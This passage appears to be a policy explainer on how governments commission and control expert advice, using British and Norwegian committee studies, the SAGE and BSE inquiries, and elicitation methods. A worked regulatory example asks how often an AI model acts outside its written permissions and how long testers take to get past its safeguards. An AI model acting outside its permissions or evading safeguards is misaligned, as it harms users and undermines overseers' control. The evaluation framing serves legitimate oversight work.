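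A decision-maker can also try to reward disclosure. Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, gives an example in which an investor does not realise that the best asset depends on the exchange rate. The investor's best single choice is worth 3 to the investor and 2 to the broker. If the broker explains this, the investor can make the choice depend on the exchange rate, which is worth 5 to the investor but only 1 to the broker, so the broker keeps quiet. If the investor first promises to keep the original choice unless the broker agrees to replace it, the best plan the broker will accept is worth 4 to the investor and 3 to the broker, so both gain from disclosure in this example.

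Piermont proves that a commitment of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for full disclosure. He also points out that a politician redrafting a law could hardly make a believable promise to respect a scientific adviser's veto, and that without such a promise no scheme can guarantee that the adviser reveals everything. This is discouraging for anyone designing an advisory body, but it rules out only the guarantee. Many experts volunteer options anyway, because they want the better policy or would be embarrassed if a colleague mentioned the option first.

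Theory doesn't always predict that informed parties will stay silent, either. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) contains an example in which every type of informed party ends up telling the decision-maker about a possibility the decision-maker had overlooked. The result depends on what the informed parties expect the decision-maker to believe, and the argument fails if one of them is confident enough that silence will get a favourable response.

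Auster and Pavoni's model fits advisory bodies only loosely. Its expert takes the final action, while an advisory body only recommends one. Only the expert in the model can mention the hidden option, but a minister also hears from critics, companies and newspapers. A minister who hears about a light reporting duty and a near-ban can also often guess that there is something between them. Auster and Pavoni note that a superior who could describe the intermediate options, but doubted they were available, would approve the whole range. Their result is therefore most relevant to technical choices where an outsider could not describe the middle option.

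### What members of British committees report

All three models mainly concern experts who use their position against the decision-maker. A designer should also ask whether governments influence their advisers. The largest body of evidence from committee members is the 2015 survey reported in *Politicians in white coats*. The researchers found 83 British scientific advisory committees but could get membership details for only 46. They emailed 618 addresses, 53 of which bounced, and 338 of the remaining 565 people replied (60%). Two thirds of those who replied described themselves as scientists or scientific experts.

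Members named the two most important sources of their committee's agenda. The researchers accept that government may dominate these agendas, and note that the "on tap" view of experts would predict this. Fewer than one in five members named another advisory body or another public body as a main source. Those who did were more likely than other members to report that "blue skies" (broad, long-range) topics were an important part of their work. Members who named government as a main source were no more likely than others to report such topics, and were less likely to report work on implementation or individual cases. That detailed work seems to have come from the committees' terms of reference.

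Only 3% of members reported that no civil servants besides the secretariat came to meetings, and 38% served alongside civil servants who were full members. The secretariat mainly put together the agenda and prepared the minutes, but just 13% of members thought the secretariat was neutral less than half the time. When asked whether civil servants could have a significant impact on the committee's decisions, 14% of members said they did more than half the time, 49% said sometimes and 37% said never.

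Most members also believed that the government listened to them. According to 46%, it followed their committee's advice always or nearly always, and another 39% put it at more than half the time. The answers varied with the type of work:

| Individual cases in the committee's work | Members reporting that advice was always followed |
|---|---|
| A major part | 56% |
| A minor part | 40% |
| None | 33% |

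A government can more easily accept a recommendation about one veterinary medicine than one about farming policy, so this gap doesn't show that a narrow remit produces better advice. Uncertainty was associated with a similar difference. Of the scientists who thought the science before their committee was fairly certain, 59% reported that its advice was always followed, compared with 38% of those who thought it was less certain. A committee on frontier AI should expect the lower figure in both comparisons.

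The researchers concluded that government steering was rare, and one of their comparisons supports this. If officials were steering committees toward what the government already wanted, governments should follow advice more often when civil servants had more influence over it. Instead, 51% of members who believed that civil servants never had a big impact reported that advice was always followed, compared with 20% of those who believed that civil servants always had a big impact. However, the difference was not statistically significant.

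The bigger problem is that the members reported all of this themselves. They may prefer to believe they are independent and influential, or may worry about reappointment, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot tell how much this affected the answers. The percentages also describe members, not committees, so a large, contented committee counts for more than a small, unhappy one. Some unhappy committees may have disappeared before the survey. The researchers mention a panel on badger culling, set up in 1996, that was disbanded in 2003 partly because its varied members struggled to agree.

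Even candid members can report only the steering they see. If an official leaves an awkward question out of the remit or picks a different chair, the meetings that follow may be free of any pressure. Members' survey comments also show how hard steering is to judge. One member thought civil servants were "very skilled at steering the group" away from trouble without intervening openly, and another described the secretariat as "influential but neutral", though both might have been watching similar behaviour.

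### How Norwegian ministries steer commissions

*Political and administrative control of expert groups* (Hesstvedt and Christensen, 2021) examined 413 temporary Norwegian commissions from 1990 onwards, each with at least one academic member, and drew on interviews with 11 academics and 15 civil servants who had worked on such bodies. None of the civil servants could recall a minister trying to influence a commission once it had started work. Ministers had already exerted the influence they wanted by then, because the cabinet decides both the mandate and the membership.

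One health official remembered a mandate to assess whether a policy programme should continue, worded so that the commission was plainly supposed to propose cuts. Civil servants usually write the first draft of the mandate, and another official described the finance ministry's approach as "the questions you ask determine the answers you get". A commission can answer a question with complete independence after someone else has worded it to rule out most of the answers. The British survey could hardly have picked this up.

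Civil servants, unlike ministers, also stepped in while the work was under way, mainly through the secretariat. On average a commission had 3.5 secretaries, 1.7 of them from the ministry that had appointed it. The secretaries did much of the writing. One academic found that, between meetings, the secretariat had deleted text the members had agreed on and added new material. A chair who told the secretaries to follow the commission's instructions instead of the ministry's reported that they "got furious".

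These secretaries were in a similar position to Romer and Rosenthal's officials. Members can amend a draft in principle, but if they meet once a month and have other jobs, rewriting a chapter is much harder than accepting it. The secretariat's control is worth more as the deadline approaches, because the alternative to its draft is then a late report or no report.

Hesstvedt and Christensen also looked for political selection. They counted academics who had served on several commissions, but only under left-wing governments or only under centre-right ones. An average commission had 2.55 academics, of whom 0.57, a little over a fifth, fitted this description. This probably overstates deliberate selection, because if the two sides governed for equal periods and chose academics at random, half of those appointed exactly twice would fit the description by chance.

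The comparison between ministries is more convincing, since chance should affect them all similarly. After adjusting for the size of the group, commissions under the finance ministry had significantly more of these academics, more secretaries from the ministry and more senior officials among their members. Commissions under the culture ministry tended to have fewer. Governments apparently steer commissions most where the money and political stakes are largest, and frontier AI increasingly looks like such a subject.

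In a later draft, *Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions*, Forum and Hesstvedt (2025) compare more than 15,000 commission members with candidate lists from Norwegian elections from 1972 to 2023. They argue that the commissions have been more partisan than scholars had assumed.

Neither Norwegian study shows that the steering worked. Hesstvedt and Christensen say they did not measure whether control changed what the commissions recommended or what the government did. Ministry staff may also be on secretariats because they know the subject, and several academics valued them for that. Ministries seem to have the means to control an agenda, and some of their officials seem to use them, but the size of the effect is unknown.

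The British and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem. The British committees mostly did low-profile technical work, where governments have little reason to interfere, and the British researchers offer this as one explanation for their findings. Norwegian commissions deal with matters such as tax reform. A body advising on whether a company may release its most capable model would be more like a Norwegian commission under the finance ministry than a British committee on animal medicines.

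### Reading a charter

In an advisory body's charter, its founding document, the procedural clauses usually matter more for agenda control than the scope clause, which sets out the subjects the body may discuss. American federal committees are an example.

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly out of concern that industry groups were using advisory committees to influence federal agencies. Under the Act, a committee may meet only if a designated federal officer calls the meeting or approves it in advance. The officer must also approve the agenda, unless the committee advises the President. The officer must chair or attend every meeting and can adjourn it whenever he or she judges that to be in the public interest.

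Suppose an agency sets up a committee that may advise on "all matters relating to the safety of frontier AI models", but an officer decides what it discusses. If the members want to discuss automated AI research and the officer prefers testing standards, they will discuss testing standards. In practice the committee is a commissioned body with a wide remit, although its scope clause makes it look like an agenda-setting one.

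The Act protects the committee's answers by requiring the agency to make sure that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest inappropriately influences the advice. The Union of Concerned Scientists lists independence first among the hallmarks of federal science committees. The Act's protection covers only what members conclude about items that reach the agenda.

There is a reasonable case for the officer's power over the agenda. Without it, a committee with several industry members could spend its meetings on whatever the industry wanted to discuss, at public expense and with the appearance of official backing. Unlike the members, the officer answers to an agency that answers to elected politicians. Whether the officer should have this power depends on whether private interests are more likely to capture the committee than the agency is to avoid an uncomfortable subject. Both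 are plausible for frontier AI, since many leading experts work for the developers and governments have their own reasons to want the technology quickly.

In Britain, the type of advisory body can suggest how much influence it has over the agenda. According to the UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), a science advisory council covers its department's whole scientific remit and can advise on which committees the department needs. A scientific advisory committee covers a narrower topic. A council can therefore influence which questions other experts receive, even if it cannot compel anyone to ask them.

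For any other body, the following points will usually reveal who is in control.

| What to look for | Members have control if | Somebody else has control if |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | The chair or a set number of members can call one | An official must call or approve it |
| Agenda | Members can add an item without permission | An official approves the final list |
| Drafting | The body hires and directs its own staff | The requester lends its staff and remains their employer |
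| Membership | Terms are long and not renewable | The requester decides on renewals alone |
| Delivery | The body sends and publishes its own advice | Advice goes through the office it concerns |

Some of these points matter more than others. A member who cannot add an agenda item can still raise it while discussing another one, as the physicists did in 1945 when they used a question about the scope of atomic research to write about international agreements. The requester's own staff are harder to get around because they affect every paper. Control over delivery matters most when the advice is a warning, since an official who dislikes it may be able to delay it until after the decision is made.

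Members can also have more or less control in practice than the written rules give them. A federal officer may approve everything the members suggest, and a body with full formal rights over its agenda may never use them because its secretariat fills the agenda first. An outsider can check this by finding out who proposed each agenda item over the last two years. This is easier for American committees than for most, because the Act generally requires public notice of meetings and detailed minutes.

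Agendas and minutes seldom record the items that somebody proposed and an official turned down. A clause in the charter can fill this gap by requiring the secretariat to publish each refused item, who refused it and why. Officials keep the power to refuse items, but members and outsiders can see how they use it.

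## Writing the question for a commissioned body

If a question is badly written, a commissioned body can do careful work and still give the requester nothing to act on. British officials call the written request a commission, and the word has that meaning here, although the Norwegian commissions were groups of people. A good commission has seven parts.

| Part | What the requester writes | What experts tend to do without it |
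|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who will decide what, and when | Survey the whole subject |
| Aims | What would count as success, and what is out of bounds | Guess, often from politicians' public remarks |
| Options | The choices under consideration, with leave to add others | Study the options that look politically possible |
| Assumptions | What to take as given | Each choose their own, so that results don't compare |
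| Deadline | A date, and what to drop if time runs short | Answer well, but too late |
| Form of answer | A number, a range, a ranking or conditional advice | Recommend when the requester wanted a fact, or the reverse |
| Right to challenge | Leave to send the question back, and the name of someone who must reply | Answer a question they think is wrong |

The decision comes first because the other parts depend on it. Before sending the question, the requester should write down what they would do after each possible answer, to check that the answer could change the decision.

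Britain has held long public inquiries into two episodes in which some of these parts were missing, so what the experts did instead is unusually well documented.

### What the government did not tell SAGE

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser assembles it afresh for each emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic it met 105 times and produced or considered more than 1,200 papers, according to evidence from Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office that supported it (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023*, 2023).

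The inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, judged that SAGE's advice was good but many of the requests for it were poor. Some were too narrow. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, recalled questions that were "too granular for the evidence that was available", and the modelling sub-group was swamped with requests to model very specific scenarios. Others were too broad or vague, and members had to clarify them before starting work, which delayed the advice. Departments also went straight to the sub-groups, sometimes with deadlines that one chair called "almost impossible".

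The missing aims were probably worse than the bad wording. Participants often did not know what the government was trying to achieve or what it had ruled out. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that his group had been slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because "it was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable." The modellers had filled a gap in the commission with a guess about politics, which was outside their expertise, and the guess delayed their detailed work on an option that ministers adopted on 23 March.

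Wales had a similar problem. Robert Hoyle, a government scientist, asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was and was told, in effect, that it was to reduce harm. Advisers cannot use an aim like that to rank the options, because closing schools reduces some harms and increases others.

Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling sub-group, gave the technical reason why modellers need to know the aims. "We cannot make a policy-neutral model," he told the inquiry, as reported in openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'*. The number of future infections depends on how much people mix, which depends on when the government steps in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people catch a virus today and that daily infections double every four days until restrictions begin. Even if two modellers agree completely about the virus, one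 who expects the government to act after 12 days will forecast a peak of 8,000 infections a day, while one who expects it to act after 20 days will forecast 32,000.

Matters improved around the end of 2020, when Cabinet Office officials began attending the modellers' meetings. The modellers gathered that success now meant avoiding a major surge over the following six months. With that aim, they could give definite advice to lift restrictions slowly and in order, so that the data could show the effect of each step before the next. The comparison isn't clean, because by then the country also had vaccines and much better data.

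It is hard to say how much harm the poorly written commissions did. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if lockdown had come a week earlier, but nobody has worked out how much of the delay came from badly written requests. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022) puts much of the blame on the government's failure at critical times to take adequate account of the evidence. Events in the autumn of 2020 fit that explanation better, because ministers had been warned by then and still chose weak restrictions. Most of the complaints about the questions also came from the people who had to answer them. A better commission would probably have given ministers a worked-out lockdown plan sooner, though they might still have waited.

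### What the inquiry asked for and what the government promised

Hallett's report lists four changes that would help in a future pandemic. Governments should set up clear channels for commissions and keep to them, have somebody refine and prioritise the requests, track requests and replies, and give the experts a better understanding of the strategy and objectives. British officials had begun sorting and tracking requests in the summer of 2020. Hallett also thought it would be useful for advisers to offer several options and leave the choice to ministers.

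Sharing objectives can expose scientific advice to political pressure. Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, protected SAGE's science from that pressure by taking care not to tell members what ministers were saying in private. As a result, members could not tell what had happened to their work. The chair of the behavioural sub-group said that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

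A requester can state an aim without stating a preferred answer. If the commission says "Keep hospital admissions below capacity, with as little lost schooling as possible", the modellers know which outcomes to measure. Adding "We would rather not close schools" would show them which finding the requester wants. If the requester publishes the commission, outsiders can check whether it states a preferred answer.

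Naming the decision-maker also protects the experts. Ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science". Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* said this gave the false impression that ministers were basing their decisions on SAGE's advice alone. As a result, some of the experts received appalling abuse and threats.

The four changes to commissioning appear in the body of the report but not among its 19 formal recommendations, which was arguably a mistake. The recommendations on scientific advice cover who attends SAGE, how to recruit experts, what to publish and how to support participants. Another is to use central taskforces to commission and combine advice. The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March that it broadly agreed. It had drafted operating plans for a pandemic taskforce, tested parts of the arrangement in a national exercise the previous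 autumn, and passed the report's other findings to policy teams "for consideration".

In its answers on SAGE and on taskforces, the government did not promise to state its objectives when it commissions advice. A taskforce would make it easier to state them, because one office would know both what ministers wanted and what the experts were working on. But that office could just as easily send out vague questions more efficiently.

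### BSE and the condition that nobody wrote down

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) is a fatal brain disease that British vets identified in cattle in 1986. In 1988 ministers asked the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to chair a small working party on its implications.

Southwood later told a public inquiry that the agriculture ministry's top civil servant, Sir Derek Andrews, had spoken to him before the group began. Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998) reported his evidence that Andrews hoped the recommendations "would not lead to any increase in public expenditure". Andrews disputed this and wrote that there was no record of anything that could be read that way.

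A written commission would have prevented the argument, whichever of them remembered correctly. Governments have limited money and can properly tell experts so. The requester could write, "Assume no new public spending, then tell us what you would add if there were some." Readers would then know that the advice assumed no new spending, and could see what the experts would add with more money.

The working party reported in February 1989. It thought BSE most unlikely to have any implications for human health, and added that if this was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious. It advised keeping certain cattle offal out of baby food but not out of food for everybody else. In *BSE: Risk, Science and Governance* (2005), the policy researchers Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone trace how assumptions about what the ministry would tolerate shaped the advice. Southwood himself later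 said that the members had thought a wider ban on cattle brains would get nowhere. Edmunds and his colleagues made much the same kind of guess about lockdown 31 years later. (The government banned the riskiest offal from all human food in November 1989 anyway.)

*The BSE Inquiry* (Phillips, Bridgeman and Ferguson-Smith, 2000) devoted one of its sixteen volumes to the working party. Part of its criticism of the remit was that the government had referred matters to outside experts that officials could have settled faster. It said departments should identify the areas for advice as precisely as possible before setting up a committee. The phrase "the implications of BSE" combined the question of how likely the disease was to harm people with the question of which precautions were worth their cost. Readers of the working party's report could not easily tell which question the words "most unlikely"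 were meant to answer.

They also criticised how the government used the report afterwards. For years ministers and officials cited it as if it had shown that the risk was remote, when it was a provisional opinion based on very little evidence. In 1990 vets diagnosed a similar disease in a pet cat, a sign that BSE might cross between species more easily than the working party had hoped, but the government kept reassuring the public. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in people. Phillips and colleagues accepted that ministers had believed what they told the public.

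A requester can reduce this danger by asking that the answer include a list of findings that would overturn it and a date after which nobody should rely on it. For Southwood, one obvious finding to list would have been spongiform encephalopathy in a cat. A minister could still quote half a sentence, but others could cite the list and the date in response.

### How American regulators came to share the question

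The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the American national academies, spent about 25 years revising its account of how science should inform regulation. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) appeared when many people suspected agencies of adjusting their science to fit decisions they had already made. The council therefore told agencies to distinguish estimating how likely and severe a harm is (risk assessment) from choosing what to do about it (risk management).

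The council divided assessment into four steps. Scientists find out whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people take in, then combine the three to estimate the risk. The council knew that these steps involved policy choices, such as whether to count benign tumours in rats, and it wanted agencies to settle them beforehand in general guidelines. It also opposed putting assessment and management in separate organisations.

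The four steps, however, do not include deciding what to assess. Suppose a town is arguing about a waste incinerator, and the residents worry mostly about accidents, asthma and the value of their houses. The agency could follow every step and produce an excellent estimate of the lifetime risk of cancer without addressing the residents' main concerns.

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the council addressed this gap by arguing that an assessment should start from the decision it is supposed to inform. Officials, scientists and the people affected should work out the question together and return to it when the analysis turns up something new.

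*Science and Decisions* (2009) made the idea a formal opening phase, called problem formulation and scoping. Before the assessment begins, managers and assessors agree on the problem, the options for dealing with it, and the information that would help them choose between those options. Some assessments of common chemicals had by then lasted over a decade, and the council wanted each assessment to be as detailed as the decision required. It kept the rule that managers must not dictate findings, and it wanted time limits on consultation so that nobody could postpone a decision indefinitely by discussing the question.

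The council bases its case for having officials and scientists write the question together on its members' experience, not on a trial, so nobody can put a figure on the benefit. But leaving the question to either side alone has an obvious flaw, because officials don't know what the science can deliver and scientists don't know what officials can do.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone locate the value choices even earlier, before any scientist starts work, when somebody decides which harms to look for, what kinds of evidence to admit, how much evidence is enough, and who gets the benefit of the doubt. Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety, and it treated the lack of proof that BSE harmed people as a reason to avoid expensive precautions. Officials presented this policy choice as what the science showed. On this view, elected decision-makers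 should make such choices in advance and in public, and scientists should work within them.

Ministers who write the assumptions can rig the answer, as with the Norwegian mandate that was plainly meant to produce cuts, and nobody can list every assumption. For both reasons, the right to challenge assumptions is more important than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. If the experts can publish an objection to an assumption, a minister who insists on a slanted one has to defend it.

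### Rewriting "Is this model safe to release?"

Suppose a regulator has six weeks to advise on a new AI model, and the options are full release, release to vetted customers first, and a three-month hold. The first draft of the question is, "Is this model safe to release?" As with the minister's question about genetically modified foods, a yes or no answer would hide the panel's value judgements. The version below leaves those judgements to the regulator. Its thresholds are all invented.

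| Question for the experts | Threshold or condition | Value judgement it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. With the safeguards off, how much more often do biology graduates complete a set of hazardous planning tasks than graduates who have only a search engine? | Concern starts at 15 percentage points | Which attackers matter, and who bears the burden of proof |
| 2. How many hours do skilled testers need to get past the safeguards, and what share of honest scientists' requests do the safeguards block? | At least 100 hours, and at most 2% | How much to inconvenience honest users in order to slow down attackers |
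| 3. In a set of long tasks, how often does the model act outside its written permissions? | At most 10 incidents a day at the expected level of use | How many incidents are tolerable in return for the model's benefits |
| 4. If a serious flaw appears after release, how fast can the company cut off access, and what damage would remain? | Within one hour | How much extra weight irreversible harm deserves |
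| 5. How do the three options compare, given the answers above? | Answer twice, with and without a rival releasing a similar model within three months | Whether a company is responsible for all the harm its model does or only for what it adds |

The burden of proof can decide the answer to question 1 before anybody collects data. Suppose 40 graduates use the model and 40 use only a search engine, and 16 of the first group and 12 of the second complete the tasks. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/40 + 0.3 × 0.7/40), or about 0.106, so the 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to +27 points.

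- If the regulator must show that the effect is above 15 points, the whole interval has to lie above 15. It doesn't, so the model passes.
- If the company must show that the effect is below 15 points, the whole interval has to lie below 15. It doesn't, so the model fails.

With groups this small, even a model that made no difference would fail under the second rule. If 12 people in each group completed the tasks, the interval would still reach about +17 points. To bring the upper end down to 15 with the same 10-point difference, the experts would need about 490 people in each group, which is not feasible in six weeks. A regulator who chooses the rule without considering the size of the trial has largely decided the result in advance. A statistician on the panel would quickly notice this, so the experts should see the commission in draft.

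Question 2 requires two numbers because a company could easily do well on either one alone. It could hold off the testers for 100 hours by blocking nearly everything, or avoid obstructing any honest scientist by blocking nothing. The regulator should also say in the commission that it will oppose full release only if the model fails both questions 1 and 2, because a model that fails question 1 might still be fit for release if its safeguards hold.

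For question 3, the threshold determines how much testing the regulator has to pay for. If the experts see no incidents in 1,000 tasks, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would get through 1,000 tasks without an incident about 5% of the time. If customers will run 100,000 tasks a day, a rate of 0.3% means 300 incidents a day. A limit of 10 a day means a rate of 0.01%, and the experts would need about 30,000 tasks without an incident to support it. If that is too many, the regulator can accept a higher limit or restrict the number of customers at first. Both options are reasonable, and the regulator should choose between them rather than leave the choice to the panel.

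On question 4, if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can take them back. On question 5, the panel gives conditional advice because it has no special knowledge of a rival's plans, and the regulator may have some. Using the search engine as the baseline in question 1 involves the same judgement. If people can already download a model that gives nearly as much help, a comparison with that model would show a much smaller effect. The regulator should replace the search engine with that model if it cares only about added harm, but not if it cares about total harm.

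Even together, the five answers don't establish that the model is safe. The panel might find that the model passes on misuse but fails on permissions, and the regulator would then have to decide whether vetted customers could tolerate that failure. How the panel should reach its numbers and what to do when its members disagree are separate problems.

The commission should end with a sixth question, "What should we have asked?" The experts should answer it in the first week, while the regulator can still change the other five, and again at the end. Medley's evidence shows why they need a place to raise points the other questions miss. He said that by the end of February 2020 his group was clear that Covid would overwhelm the health service. Counsel to the inquiry asked why they hadn't just said so, since the minutes of a SAGE meeting that month recorded only a need for worst-case planning.

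Experts who are busy or polite will be tempted to answer "nothing". A more pointed question might get more out of them, such as "Which options did you leave out because you assumed we would refuse them?" Southwood could have answered with a wider ban on cattle brains, and Edmunds with a lockdown.

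## Getting a usable answer from commissioned experts

A good question can still get a poor answer if the requester puts six experts in a room and asks what they think. The most senior person may speak first, the others shift towards that view, and the minutes record an opinion that some of them never held. *Structured elicitation*, a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical judgements, reduces this problem. It suits quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as how often a new model will act outside its permissions once thousands of customers are using it. If a test can produce the number before the deadline, the requester should pay for that instead.

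### Choosing and briefing the respondents

The requester should choose respondents separately for each question. People who break safeguards for a living can estimate how long a safeguard will hold, but they may know little about how biology graduates plan an experiment. Reputation is a poor guide within a field. Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, found that experts expected their more eminent colleagues to estimate better, and that those colleagues didn't. (Rules on conflicts of interest matter too, but they belong with the choice of a body's members.)

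Adding experts helps less if they all read the same papers. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* experts' answers is about as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.6 are about as accurate as 1.6 independent experts, and ten with a correlation of 0.2 are about as accurate as 3.6. So a panel of ten from two similar laboratories might improve more by replacing five of them with outsiders than by adding another ten insiders.

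Every expert should then get the same briefing, with the data, the definitions, and a few practice questions whose answers are supplied afterwards. A facilitator can ask each expert to restate the question, which quickly shows whether they all understand "incident" the same way.

An internal survey by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how a survey can fail to produce a usable answer. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and cited the survey, which covered how people used them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence either way. It considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such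 surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but on the basis of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. It has four steps:

1. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons, especially the reasons for the extreme answers.
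3. Each expert revises privately.
4. The facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers stop moving.

*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The highest estimate was 100 times the lowest at first and about twice the lowest by the end. The final range was never tested against a real attack, so the trial showed that Delphi produces agreement but not that the agreement is accurate.

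Studies that used questions with known answers provide better evidence. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted the studies that had compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi beat a simple average of first answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. These studies often used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over fully to specialists.

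The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps the private answers but lets the experts talk to each other. They investigate the question and answer it alone, discuss the anonymous results as a group, guided by a facilitator, and then make a second private estimate. The facilitator averages these second estimates without requiring the experts to agree.

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and then their confidence that the true value lies in the range. Confidence comes last because people asked directly for a 90% range usually make it too narrow. Suppose an expert expects between 4 and 40 permission incidents a day, with a best guess of 10, and is 60% confident in that range. To convert it to a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The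 lower end becomes 10 − 6 × 1.5 = 1 and the upper end becomes 10 + 30 × 1.5 = 55. Once every expert's range is converted to 90%, the ranges are comparable and the analyst can average them.

Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They had 76 people in eight groups estimate 14 future quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, then compared the estimates with the outcomes. Pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion improved both, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. The whole exercise was remote, so a regulator with six weeks could run one.

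### Cooke's weights

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke thought weight should depend on measured performance, and set out his "classical model" in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Alongside the real questions, experts answer about ten *seed questions*, whose answers only the analyst knows. For each one, they give three values, which the true answer should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time.

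The *calibration* score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert scores about 0.55 if all ten true answers fall inside their 5–95% ranges, with five on each side of the middle value. The score drops to about 0.05 if three answers fall below the ranges, one falls above, and the other six split four and two around the middle value. The *information* score measures how narrow the ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score.

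| | Calibration | Information | Product | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.69 ≈ 0.87 |
| Expert B | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.69 ≈ 0.13 |

B is more precise but gets only 13% of the weight, because calibration varies far more between experts than information does. Suppose A puts the chance that a model's incident rate will exceed the regulator's limit at 20%, and B puts it at 70%. The weighted answer is 0.87 × 20 + 0.13 × 70, or about 27%, while a plain average gives 45%. Many studies also drop anyone below a minimum calibration score, and if that removed B, the answer would be 20%. A regulator who would delay release if the chance were above one in three has to choose the weighting rule before seeing the estimates, because choosing it afterwards would let the regulator pick the result.

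*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies. About seven in ten of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, a good reason not to rely on any single expert. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one study when the same seed questions were used to set and test the weights. That comparison overstates the advantage, so Colson and Cooke also set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The advantage shrank but remained. In 2008, Robert Clemen had run a similar check on fewer studies and found no significant advantage. Performance weights probably help on average, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

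The bigger difficulty for frontier AI is finding seed questions that resemble the real one. AI companies hold thousands of unpublished test results on older models, which would make good seeds for a question about how a new model will do on similar tests, as long as the company's own staff are not among the respondents. There is no such stock of past cases for a question about losing control of automated research. An expert who is well calibrated on test scores may be no better than anyone else at answering that question, but Cooke's formula would still give that expert most of the weight.

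### Panels on AI risk

Recent panels have dealt with this by asking about smaller steps or attaching conditions to their questions. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when specialists assumed that an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed better safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

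Most of the specialists expected AI to pass that test only after 2030, but a model had already passed it by the time the study came out. Their answer was still usable because they had given a separate estimate for the case in which AI passed. However, nobody can check the 1.5% directly, and people who misjudged the date by five years may have misjudged the risk too.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, broke cyberattacks into steps. A Delphi panel estimated how much a model with a given benchmark score would help attackers at each step, and a simulation combined the estimates. Experts find it easier to judge one step than a whole attack, and a critic can dispute one number without rejecting the rest. The total can still be wrong if the analysis leaves out a kind of attack. Weinberg raised the same problem with reactor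 safety figures.

### One answer or several

Suppose two panels of ten experts estimate the probability that a new model is dangerous. On the first panel, all ten say 21%. On the second, five say 2% and five say 40%. The average is 21% for both panels, although no one on the second gave that estimate.

The earlier example of release and delay shows why the difference matters. Releasing a dangerous model cost 100 and delay always cost 10, so the company should delay whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. Both panels' averages are above that, so the company would delay at a cost of 10. But the two camps in the divided panel may disagree about something specific, such as whether the safeguards will survive a new kind of attack. If the camps are equally likely to be right and a quick test would show which one is, the company would release half the time, at an expected cost of 2, and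 delay the other half, at a cost of 10. That averages 6, compared with 10 without the test, so the test is worth up to 4. A report that gave only the 21% average would leave out the disagreement that makes the test worth running.

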